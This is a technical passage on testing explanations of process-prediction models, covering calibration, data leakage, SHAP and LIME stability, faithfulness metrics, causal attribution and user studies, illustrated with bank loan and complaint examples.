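A model that was accurate for its training period can become inaccurate when the process changes. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* gives the example of Swiss motorways, which have become safer. A model of accident claims from 2000 would fit the years 2015 to 2020 badly, although it may have been a good model in its time. An analyst can check for such a change by plotting the observed frequency and the mean prediction by month or quarter. If the process has changed, the two lines match at first and then separate. If they never matched, even on held-out cases from the training period, the model was wrong from the start.

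With few cases, a change is hard to distinguish from chance. Dana's complaint rate fell from 9 of 12 cases to 12 of 40, which could still be chance. If her true rate had been 30% throughout, the probability of 9 or more complaints in 12 cases would have been only 0.17%. But among 200 employees with the same rate and 12 cases each, there is a 29% chance that at least one would have a record this bad, and Dana appeared in the explanation because her record was extreme.

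If complaints became rarer as Dana gained experience, her first 20 held-out cases should contain more of them than her last 20. Six complaints in each group would show no such decline and make chance a more likely explanation. In either case, the bank should retrain the model with these 40 cases included, then test it on new held-out cases, because the 40 are now part of the training data.

### Faults that the three numbers miss

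Data leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. The frequency, the mean prediction and the attribution can then agree perfectly, because the held-out cases contain the same leak.

Sindhgatta and colleagues found an example in a log of 1,051 building permit cases from a Dutch municipality. The model predicted whether activity 08_AWB45_020_1 would follow an earlier one. The explanations showed that it relied on counts of that same activity and of two others, 08_AWB45_020_2 and 08_AWB45_010. In 68% of the cases, 08_AWB45_020_2 came after the activity to be predicted. The model was accurate largely because many prefixes already contained the predicted activity or activities that follow it.

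The evidence about 08_AWB45_010 is less clear. In 2019 the researchers wrote that it occurred at the same time as the predicted activity in 50% of the cases, but in 2021 they wrote that it occurred before the predicted activity in 50%. The order matters because an activity that comes earlier is a legitimate input. To remove the leak, the analyst has to end each prefix before the event that decides the outcome, as the benchmark did for one of the hospital outcomes, then retrain the model and count again.

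Elkhawaga and colleagues report a similar warning sign without calling it leakage. In two versions of the sepsis log, an attribute named "remainingtime" was clearly associated with the outcome. Nobody knows the remaining time while a case is running, so this attribute would have given a model information from the future. In the loan logs, the attribute "min_event_nr" was among the five most strongly associated with the outcome even though its value never changed. A constant carries no information about an outcome, so either the estimate was wrong or the attribute was not quite constant.

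Checking the base rate can also expose errors. For one sepsis outcome, the study reports a share of 0.0026, or two of 776 patients. Yaacov and colleagues report 15% for what appears to be the same outcome. If only two patients had it, any explanation of that model could rest on at most two positive cases.

Checking an attribute in the log is useful only if the analyst measures the right quantity. In the hospital log, XGBoost's most important attribute for predicting remaining time was the diagnosis code DC822. Sindhgatta and colleagues found that 82% of the events with this code had an elapsed time of zero, but could not explain the connection without medical knowledge. A more direct test would have compared the remaining time of patients with and without the code at the same stage of treatment.

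Ouyang and colleagues also question whether a model of remaining time should rely on such fixed attributes at all. The Italian bank's closures suggest that it can, since inheritances took about twice as long as other closures and the closure type does not change during a case. One would have to check the log to find out whether DC822 is equally useful.

### Why changing the attribute may not change the outcome

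Even if 22 of Dana's 40 customers had complained, and all three numbers had agreed, giving her applications to someone else might not have prevented any complaints. Her team leader may have been sending her the angriest customers. Replacing Dana in the model's input changes the prediction without changing the customers. The bank could find out whether Dana's handling leads to complaints by assigning applications to her and her colleagues at random for a few months and comparing how often their customers complain.

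Yaacov and colleagues use the example of a road accident that causes both a broken arm and a death to illustrate a related problem. Broken arms would be correlated with deaths in hospital records, but preventing the fracture would not prevent the death.

Their method, AC4PM, aims to separate the events that made a difference to a prediction from those that merely accompanied them. It builds on a theory of actual causality by Halpern and Pearl, which deals with what caused a particular event rather than with general tendencies. A set of events is an actual cause of a prediction if three conditions hold:

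- The events and the prediction both occurred.
- With other events in their place, and possibly some of the remaining events held fixed, the prediction would have been different.
- No smaller part of the set would have been enough.

The causal model assumes that each event may depend on any earlier event but not on later ones, and that unrecorded outside factors determine the rest. The method considers only alternative traces that the process could produce, so it would not remove a multiple organ failure from a patient's history and leave the cardiac arrest that resulted from it. The current version represents each event only by its activity name and position. It leaves out handlers, amounts and closure types, so it could not examine the claim about Dana.

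Since the true causal model is unknown, AC4PM approximates it from examples. It uses the training traces and 100 simulated traces that resemble the case, generated by an LSTM trained to predict the next event. It then looks for traces with a different prediction and, in each, for the shortest prefix such that every available trace starting with it also has the different prediction. The events changed in that prefix are a candidate cause, which AC4PM discards if a smaller subset of them is enough to change the prediction. Each event in a cause of n events gets a responsibility of 1/(n + 1), so an event that is sufficient alone gets 1/2, and each event in a cause of three gets 1/4.

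Yaacov and colleagues compared AC4PM with LIME and a sampling version of SHAP on 22 datasets from nine real logs, with an XGBoost model and a neural network for each. They explained ten correctly predicted cases per dataset, ten times each. To measure an explanation's length, they added events in order of importance until all cases in the data that shared those events had the same prediction.

| | Neural network | XGBoost |
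|---|---|---|
| Datasets where AC4PM was the most stable | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22, and one tie |
| Datasets where AC4PM gave the shortest explanations | 18 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Datasets where SHAP ran out of memory | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

AC4PM's advantage in stability comes almost entirely from the datasets on which SHAP failed. On the datasets where all three methods finished, AC4PM was the most stable on only one of ten when explaining the neural network, and tied for first on one of ten when explaining XGBoost. It took up to 11 minutes per explanation, while LIME took at most 41 seconds.

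The short explanations also need some caution because they can rest on very few cases. In the permit log, the 1,051 cases follow 1,049 different sequences of activities, so a few events may match only one case. The requirement that all matching cases have the same prediction is then easy to meet. Reporting the number of matching cases would show how often this happened.

Yaacov and colleagues leave comparing their explanations with known causes to future work. The simulated traces also make a causal reading less reliable, because the LSTM learns which events follow one another in the log, not what would happen if someone intervened. If customers who call the bank are usually already unhappy, the simulator will produce more complaints after a call, whether or not the call contributed to them.

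## What this check adds to other tests of explanations

The explanation about Dana would have passed most of the tests that researchers apply to explanations of process predictions. When the analyst replaced her in the model's input, the prediction changed by as much as the attribution implied, so the explanation was faithful. An exact Shapley program would have given the same 28 points on every run, and a team leader could easily have read them on a chart. Only the outcomes of her 40 held-out cases showed that the model was wrong about her. The faulty program's explanation, which gave credit to the broker, passed the check against case counts, but changing the broker in the model's input would have left the prediction the same.

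Researchers often sort tests of explanations into three levels proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim. Application-grounded tests observe the intended users at their real work, human-grounded tests give lay people simplified tasks, and functionally grounded tests involve no people. The review by Mehdiyev and colleagues covers all three and lists missing evaluation evidence among the field's gaps. According to *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025), evaluations in process prediction focus mainly on functional measures such as fidelity, or faithfulness. Counting cases is also a functional test, but unlike most of the others, it uses the recorded outcomes.

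| Test | What it measures | Faults it can find that a count misses | Faults it misses that a count can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | whether repeated runs give the same explanation | random variation in the explainer | the same wrong answer on every run |
| Faithfulness | whether the prediction depends on the attributes named | credit to attributes that the model ignores | a model that is wrong about the cases |
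| Known process | whether the explanation recovers rules built into a simulation | credit to attributes that only accompany the cause | accidental patterns and recording errors in the real log |
| User study | whether people understand the explanation and decide well with it | charts that people misread | convincing explanations of wrong predictions |

### Stability

In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues trained XGBoost models on three logs: 220 cases from a manufacturer, a hospital's sepsis cases and 4,685 loan applications. They explained each prediction in a sample of test cases ten times with SHAP and ten times with LIME, without changing the model.

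Their main measure of stability compares the ten most important attributes in each run. Write d for the number of attributes, k for the number selected (here ten) and sᵢ² for the variance, across the runs, of an indicator that is 1 when attribute i makes the list and 0 when it does not. Then

stability = 1 − (average of sᵢ² over all attributes) / [ (k/d) × (1 − k/d) ]

The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce, so a score of 1 means the lists are identical, and a score near 0 means they overlap no more than randomly selected lists would.

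SHAP scored 1.00 with every log and encoding, as expected if it used the exact method for tree-based models, which repeats the same calculation on every run. LIME scored 0.81 on the loans when one model with activity counts covered all prefix lengths, but only 0.24 with an event-by-event encoding and a separate model for each length. At 0.24, two runs typically share about three of their ten attributes.

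A count of past cases would not reveal this. A claim's frequency in the log doesn't depend on which run produced the claim, so the log might support the claims from both runs. Checking stability first makes sense, because there is little point in counting cases for a claim that would disappear if the analyst ran the program again.

A related measure in the same study uses the attributions themselves, dividing each one's variance across runs by its absolute average and subtracting the mean of these ratios from 1. LIME's lowest score was −0.04, for the sepsis log. But the score depends on the unit of the attributions. Expressing them in percentage points instead of probabilities multiplies the variance by 10,000 and the average by 100, so the ratio grows 100-fold. Scores are therefore comparable only when the explanations use the same scale.

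### Changing what the explanation names

The usual way to test faithfulness is to change the attributes that the explanation calls important and see how much the prediction moves. Velmurugan and her co-authors took the 10% of attributes that appeared most often across the ten explanations of a case. They replaced each value with a random one from outside the range given in the explanation. SHAP gives no ranges, so they looked for the values that had similar SHAP attributions elsewhere in the test set. They made ten altered copies per case and computed

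score = average of |original probability − new probability| / original probability

The probability is for the outcome the model originally predicted. A higher score means the prediction depended more on the attributes in the explanation.

Most average scores were between 0.26 and 0.56, which the study describes as low to moderate, and SHAP scored slightly higher than LIME. Both methods generally scored lowest when a single model with activity counts covered all prefix lengths, the setup that had given the most accurate predictions in the benchmark by Teinemaa and colleagues. *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction* (Stevens and De Smedt, 2022) mentions a later test that changed values both inside and outside the ranges in the explanations and also gave low-to-moderate scores for both methods.

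A low score is hard to interpret without knowing what a correct explanation would have scored. In the small loan example, the model gives a 90% chance of manual review for a home loan to a new customer. Changing "home" to "car" reduces this to 30%, a score of 0.67. Changing "new" to "existing" reduces it to 40%, a score of 0.56. An explanation that wrongly put the customer type first would therefore score only 0.11 lower than the correct one. If a prediction depends on a hundred attributes with small effects, changing the ten most important may hardly move it, so even a perfect explanation may score low.

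The formula also ignores the direction of the change. If a sign error made a program report that "home" lowers the prediction by 21 points, the score would still be 0.67. Counting is better at exposing this error, because an analyst would expect reviews to be less frequent among home loans and find that they are more frequent. A replacement test can also expose it, but only if the analyst records whether the prediction rose or fell.

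Explanations can also score well on faithfulness when the model itself is poor. On the sepsis log, the best faithfulness scores came from separate models for each prefix length with an event-by-event encoding, but these models were only 45.8% accurate on test cases in a yes-or-no task. The explanations may have described the models reasonably well, but a manager who acted on them would have been relying on predictions that were wrong more often than right. Comparing the mean prediction with the observed frequency would probably have shown the problem for some attribute values.

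Sahatova and colleagues used a better design to test their segment-level explanations, because they changed the unimportant parts of a case as well as the important ones. They trained an LSTM on the first 30 events of each case in a Dutch loan log. For each prediction, they took enough of the segments with the largest attributions to cover 40% of the events and replaced their values with averages from 100 random training cases. They then restored these segments and replaced the rest. The table shows the average relative change in the predicted chance of cancellation.

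| Unit of explanation | Predicted cancelled: important part | Predicted cancelled: rest | Predicted accepted: important part | Predicted accepted: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single events | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Segments from an earlier method | 0.77 | 0.005 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Segments split at unusual transitions | 0.77 | 0.008 | 1.28 | 0.23 |

For applications that the model expected to be cancelled, the important 40% had a very large effect and the other 60% had almost none. The contrast is weaker for predicted acceptances. Their chance of cancellation starts near zero, so a small absolute change is a large relative one. For example, an increase from 10% to 23% is a relative change of 1.3.

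Sahatova and colleagues conclude that explanations of single events are slightly more faithful than explanations of segments. Their figures support this for predicted cancellations, but for predicted acceptances, both kinds of segment did better than single events on both measures, although the results varied widely between cases.

Good scores are partly built into this test, because both the test and the attribution method replace segments with typical values. The test mainly confirms that the program calculated what it was supposed to, which is worth knowing and which a count cannot establish.

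The count would have been useful for the study's main finding, that repeated loan offers push the prediction towards cancellation. When the model wrongly predicted that an accepted application would be cancelled, the first 30 events often contained several offers. The model may overestimate the effect of repeated offers, or these may just be the errors expected from a useful but imperfect signal. To find out, an analyst could take the held-out applications with at least two offers by the 30th event and compare their cancellation rate with the model's mean prediction for them.

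### Comparing rankings

Stevens and De Smedt tested faithfulness for whole models instead of single predictions. Their benchmark has thirteen prediction tasks, drawn from logs of hospital treatments, building permits, sepsis cases and manufacturing. They trained seven types of model on each:

- logistic regression
- a logit leaf model, which is a decision tree with a logistic regression in each leaf
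- a generalised linear rule model, which gives weights to yes-or-no rules
- XGBoost
- a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees
- an LSTM
- a convolutional neural network

Stevens and De Smedt explained the logistic models and the rule model by the models' own weights, and used SHAP to explain XGBoost and the random forest. For the neural networks, they used attention weights, which determine how much each input contributes when the network combines its inputs.

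Stevens and De Smedt compared each explanation's ranking of the attributes with a ranking by permutation importance, which uses the model's errors. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The correlation averaged 0.86 for the rule model, 0.22 for logistic regression and −0.07 for the convolutional network. Of the seven models, logistic regression had the highest average AUROC and the rule model the lowest, so Stevens and De Smedt concluded that accuracy and faithfulness seem to conflict.

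This conclusion is hard to accept for logistic regression, because its explanation consists of the model's own coefficients and so can't be unfaithful to the model. The low correlation more likely reflects a difference between the two measures. A coefficient describes the effect of one unit of an attribute, so converting a duration from days to hours changes it. Permutation importance also depends on how much the attribute varies and on whether the model's predictions are accurate. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for XAI Evaluation*, warn that a poor result may be due to the evaluation method and not to the explanation. They add that researchers do not agree on the criteria for a good explanation of tabular data.

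Permutation importance is calculated from recorded outcomes, so an explanation that correctly describes a model's mistake can score badly. The attribution to "handler = Dana" was large and correct. Yet replacing Dana with another handler in her 40 held-out cases would have moved the average prediction from 55% to 27%, much closer to the observed 30%. Because the predictions would have become more accurate, the permutation importance of "handler = Dana" on those cases would have been negative, and the correct attribution would have looked unfaithful. Keeping the mean prediction and the observed frequency as separate numbers avoids confusing errors in the explanation with errors in the model.

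Another measure in the benchmark compares the ten most important attributes by type. Stevens and De Smedt introduced this measure because the rank correlation tends to fall as the number of attributes grows. If the top ten by permutation importance contains one activity attribute, two case attributes and seven event attributes, and the explanation's top ten contains two, two and six, the distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or 1.41. But two lists with the same number of each type have a distance of zero even if they share no attributes, so an explanation could include the wrong employee, activity and loan purpose and still get a perfect score.

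The benchmark also contains a test that needs no explanation. Stevens and De Smedt replaced all the attributes of one type with random values and recorded how many yes-or-no predictions changed. In one municipality's permit log, the outcome depended on whether one activity followed another. The rule model used only four activity attributes, and replacing them changed 95% of its predictions. Almost none of the LSTM's predictions changed, whichever type of attribute they replaced.

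They took this as a reason to doubt the LSTM's explanations. But the LSTM had an AUROC of 0.90 on this log, so it must have used some information in the log. Perhaps activities and event attributes carry much the same information, so the model can lose either one and rely on the other. Or nearly all the predicted probabilities may have been on the same side of 50%, in which case the model could rank the cases well even though its yes-or-no answer hardly ever changed. Recording the change in probability would help to tell these possibilities apart, but counting cases would not, because the frequencies in the log are the same for the LSTM and the rule model.

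SHAP's rankings agreed with permutation importance better than the LSTM's attention weights did on 9 of the 13 tasks for XGBoost and on 10 for the random forest. This difference may be partly due to the models rather than the explanation methods, because SHAP and attention were used on different models.

### Processes with known rules

In a simulated process, the researcher writes the rules and can compare explanations with them, as Park and colleagues did for customs holds.

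Sahatova and colleagues tested their method of dividing cases into segments on SimBank, a simulator of a fictional loan process. They selected cancelled applications in which skipping contact with headquarters led to the cancellation, and accepted applications in which contacting headquarters and calculating an offer led to the acceptance. These steps marked the correct boundaries between segments.

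| Sample | Share of detected boundaries that were correct | Share of correct boundaries detected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled applications | 88% | 93% |
| Accepted applications | 86% | 91% |

The method found most of the boundaries, but the researchers had chosen samples with clearly defined boundaries. The results apply only to the segmentation, because no one compared the attributions with the simulator's rules. A program could therefore have found every boundary and still credited the wrong segment.

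Even when the rules are known, a mismatch may occur because the explainer is wrong or because the model has not learned the rule. One solution is to explain a simple model whose workings are visible, such as a short decision tree, and compare the explanation with the tree. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* describes this approach but rejects it for its experiments, because a method that explains a simple model correctly may still fail on a complex one.

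Simulation could also show how reliable the count is. An analyst could generate many logs from rules like those in the broker example, vary how strongly the broker and the missing documents are correlated, and record how often the count rejects a correct attribution. This would give an error rate for logs with similar correlations. However, a simulated log lacks the irregularities of a real one, such as the misrecorded activities and batches of related incidents that a count may reveal.

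### Scoring agreement automatically

An analyst can check a few dozen claims by hand, but a log may produce thousands. Ghada Elkhawaga's doctoral thesis at Ulm University, *Evaluating Explainability Methods in the Context of Predictive Process Monitoring* (2024), proposes a systematic way to evaluate global explanations, which describe a model as a whole. The approach extracts facts from the event log and evaluates how consistent the explanations are with them.

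Suppose ten of a log's 50 attributes are strongly associated with the outcome, and the ten most important attributes in an explanation include six of them. A random list of ten would include two on average, so the explanation is clearly related to the log. But leaving out the other four is not necessarily an error, because the model may have used close substitutes for them or attributes that matter only in combination.

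Measuring which attributes the model relies on helps to separate these possibilities. If the model does not rely on the four missing attributes, the explanation correctly omits them. If it does, the explainer is the more likely source of the fault. In their 2022 experiments, Elkhawaga and colleagues compared the characteristics of the data, the data the model relied on and the explanations, and found both agreements and inconsistencies among them.

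Comparing important attributes also doesn't test whether an explanation gets the direction of their influence right. "Closure type" could be at the top of both lists even if the explanation wrongly showed inheritances shortening the remaining time. To check influence claims, the program has to compare the sign of each attribution with the sign of the difference in frequency and report the share that agree.

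That share also needs a reference value, because signs can agree by chance more than half the time. A few attribute values with very high frequencies can raise the base rate and leave most other values below it. Suppose 80% of the values have a frequency below the base rate, and 80% of the attributions are negative. If the two were independent, their signs would still agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the claims. An agreement of 75% would be barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, would be (75 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

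Choosing an explainer by its agreement score would be a mistake, because a program that makes no use of the model and just lists the strongest associations in the log would score highest. Such a program might suit researchers who want explanations to name only attributes associated with the outcome, but it would not help an analyst who needs to know how the model works.

### Rules with their own precision and coverage

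Some explanations already contain numbers that resemble a count. Anchors, a method published in 2018, explains a prediction with a rule that keeps the prediction almost unchanged when other attributes vary. Each rule has a coverage, the share of all cases that satisfy it, and a precision, the share of those cases for which the model makes the same prediction.

Precision is easy to mistake for a conditional frequency. In the broker example's log of 200 applications, the model predicts "review" when the probability is above 50%. The table shows both numbers, with precision calculated from those applications.

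| Rule for predicting a review | Coverage | Precision | Frequency of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents are missing | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| A broker submitted the application | 50% | 80% | 58% |

The model predicts a review for every application with missing documents, so that rule has a precision of 100%. Yet 28% of those applications went through without a review. The model's probabilities of 70% or 80% reflected this uncertainty, but converting them to yes or no removed it. A manager who saw only "precision: 100%" might assume that missing documents always lead to a review.

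High precision also does not prove that the model uses the attribute. If the bank switches to the model that uses only the documents, the broker rule still has 80% precision, because 80 of the 100 broker applications lack documents. Stevens and De Smedt give a simpler example of a rule that is easy to understand but unfaithful: if the grass is green, it will rain.

Anchors avoids part of this problem by calculating precision from altered copies instead of real cases. If the program keeps "broker" fixed and fills in the documents independently of it, half of the copies will have missing documents and the precision will fall to 50%. The model predicts a review for the same share of all 200 applications, so the rule correctly appears useless. The same choice between real cases and altered copies separates conditional from interventional attributions.

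However, altered copies can hide how few real cases support a rule. The program can generate 10,000 copies for a rule that matches a single real case, and report the rule's precision to a fraction of a percentage point. Coverage can warn readers of this, but only if they convert it into a number of cases. In the Volvo log, a coverage of 0.1% means about eight incidents.

The most informative display would include precision, the number of matching cases and the frequency of the outcome among them. Elkhawaga's thesis also evaluates rules that explain single predictions, but it assesses how easy they are to interpret rather than whether the log supports them.

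### Neighbouring cases

LIME explains a prediction with altered copies of a case, some of which could never occur. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining* (2020), Mehdiyev and Fettke propose a local explanation approach that uses real neighbouring cases instead. They intend it to help experts in a process justify the model's individual decisions, and suggest it could also help explain discrimination that statistical measures have already detected.

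Similar cases from the event log have recorded outcomes, so an analyst can use them to check a local explanation. Suppose an explanation attributes a high predicted chance of review to "home loan", and the analyst finds the 20 most similar past applications. Of these, 14 were home loans and 6 were car loans. Review followed for 8 of the home loans and 2 of the car loans.

| Neighbours | Reviews | Frequency | 95% Wilson interval |
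|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 8 of 14 | 57% | 33% to 79% |
| Car loans | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |

The direction fits the explanation, but the intervals overlap so much that the result could easily be due to chance. Including more neighbours would narrow the intervals but make the cases less similar to this application. A count over all home loans includes plenty of cases, but many have little in common with this application.

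If the analyst requires neighbours to have the same loan purpose, no car loans remain for comparison. Similarity should therefore depend on the other attributes and the stage of the case, as in matching. Each past application should appear only once.

The analyst can also compute the model's mean prediction for the same neighbours. If that mean is 80% but only half of the neighbours went to review, the model is probably too confident for applications like this one, even if it is well calibrated for home loans as a whole. An attribution for the single application would not show this.

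### Usefulness to people

An explanation can be stable, faithful and consistent with the log and still not help the person who reads it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining* lists several ways to measure an explanation's effect on people: questionnaires about how they perceive it, the number of correct choices they make, how much they learn and how likely they are to accept a recommendation.

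An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. When a persuasive explanation leads someone to accept a wrong recommendation, the acceptance rate rises but the number of correct choices falls. In the bank example, an explanation that blamed Dana would probably have persuaded her team leader, whose own records included 9 complaints from Dana's first 12 cases, and so would have scored well on a questionnaire about trust.

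User studies can reveal faults that counting cases cannot. When Galanti and colleagues tested their dashboard, participants struggled with the label "Current Cost > 18.82", although it was accurate. In *Explainable predictive process monitoring: a user evaluation* (2024), Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues examined whether people understand explanation plots and use them in decisions. Even when the log fully supports a claim, a reader may make a bad decision by mistaking days for percentage points, or a prediction for a cause.

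Chae and colleagues looked beyond comprehension to how people's decisions depend on the style of an explanation and on how accurate they believe the predictions are. Perceived accuracy is particularly relevant to counting cases. Readers who see "71% of similar past cases" beside an attribution on a dashboard may take the figure as evidence that the model is accurate, although the frequency would be the same for any model.

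An experiment could test whether counts help people or merely reassure them. Participants would decide which running applications to send for manual review. Some would see only attributions, while others would also see the frequency, the number of cases and the mean prediction. The test would include claims with known faults, such as Dana's, where the model is wrong, and the broker's, where the explainer is wrong. Researchers would then compare the decisions with what later happened to the applications. The added numbers should help with Dana's claim, because 12 complaints in 40 cases clearly conflict with a mean prediction of 55%. They could do harm with the broker's claim, because the frequency of 58% is above the base rate and makes the faulty explanation look correct.
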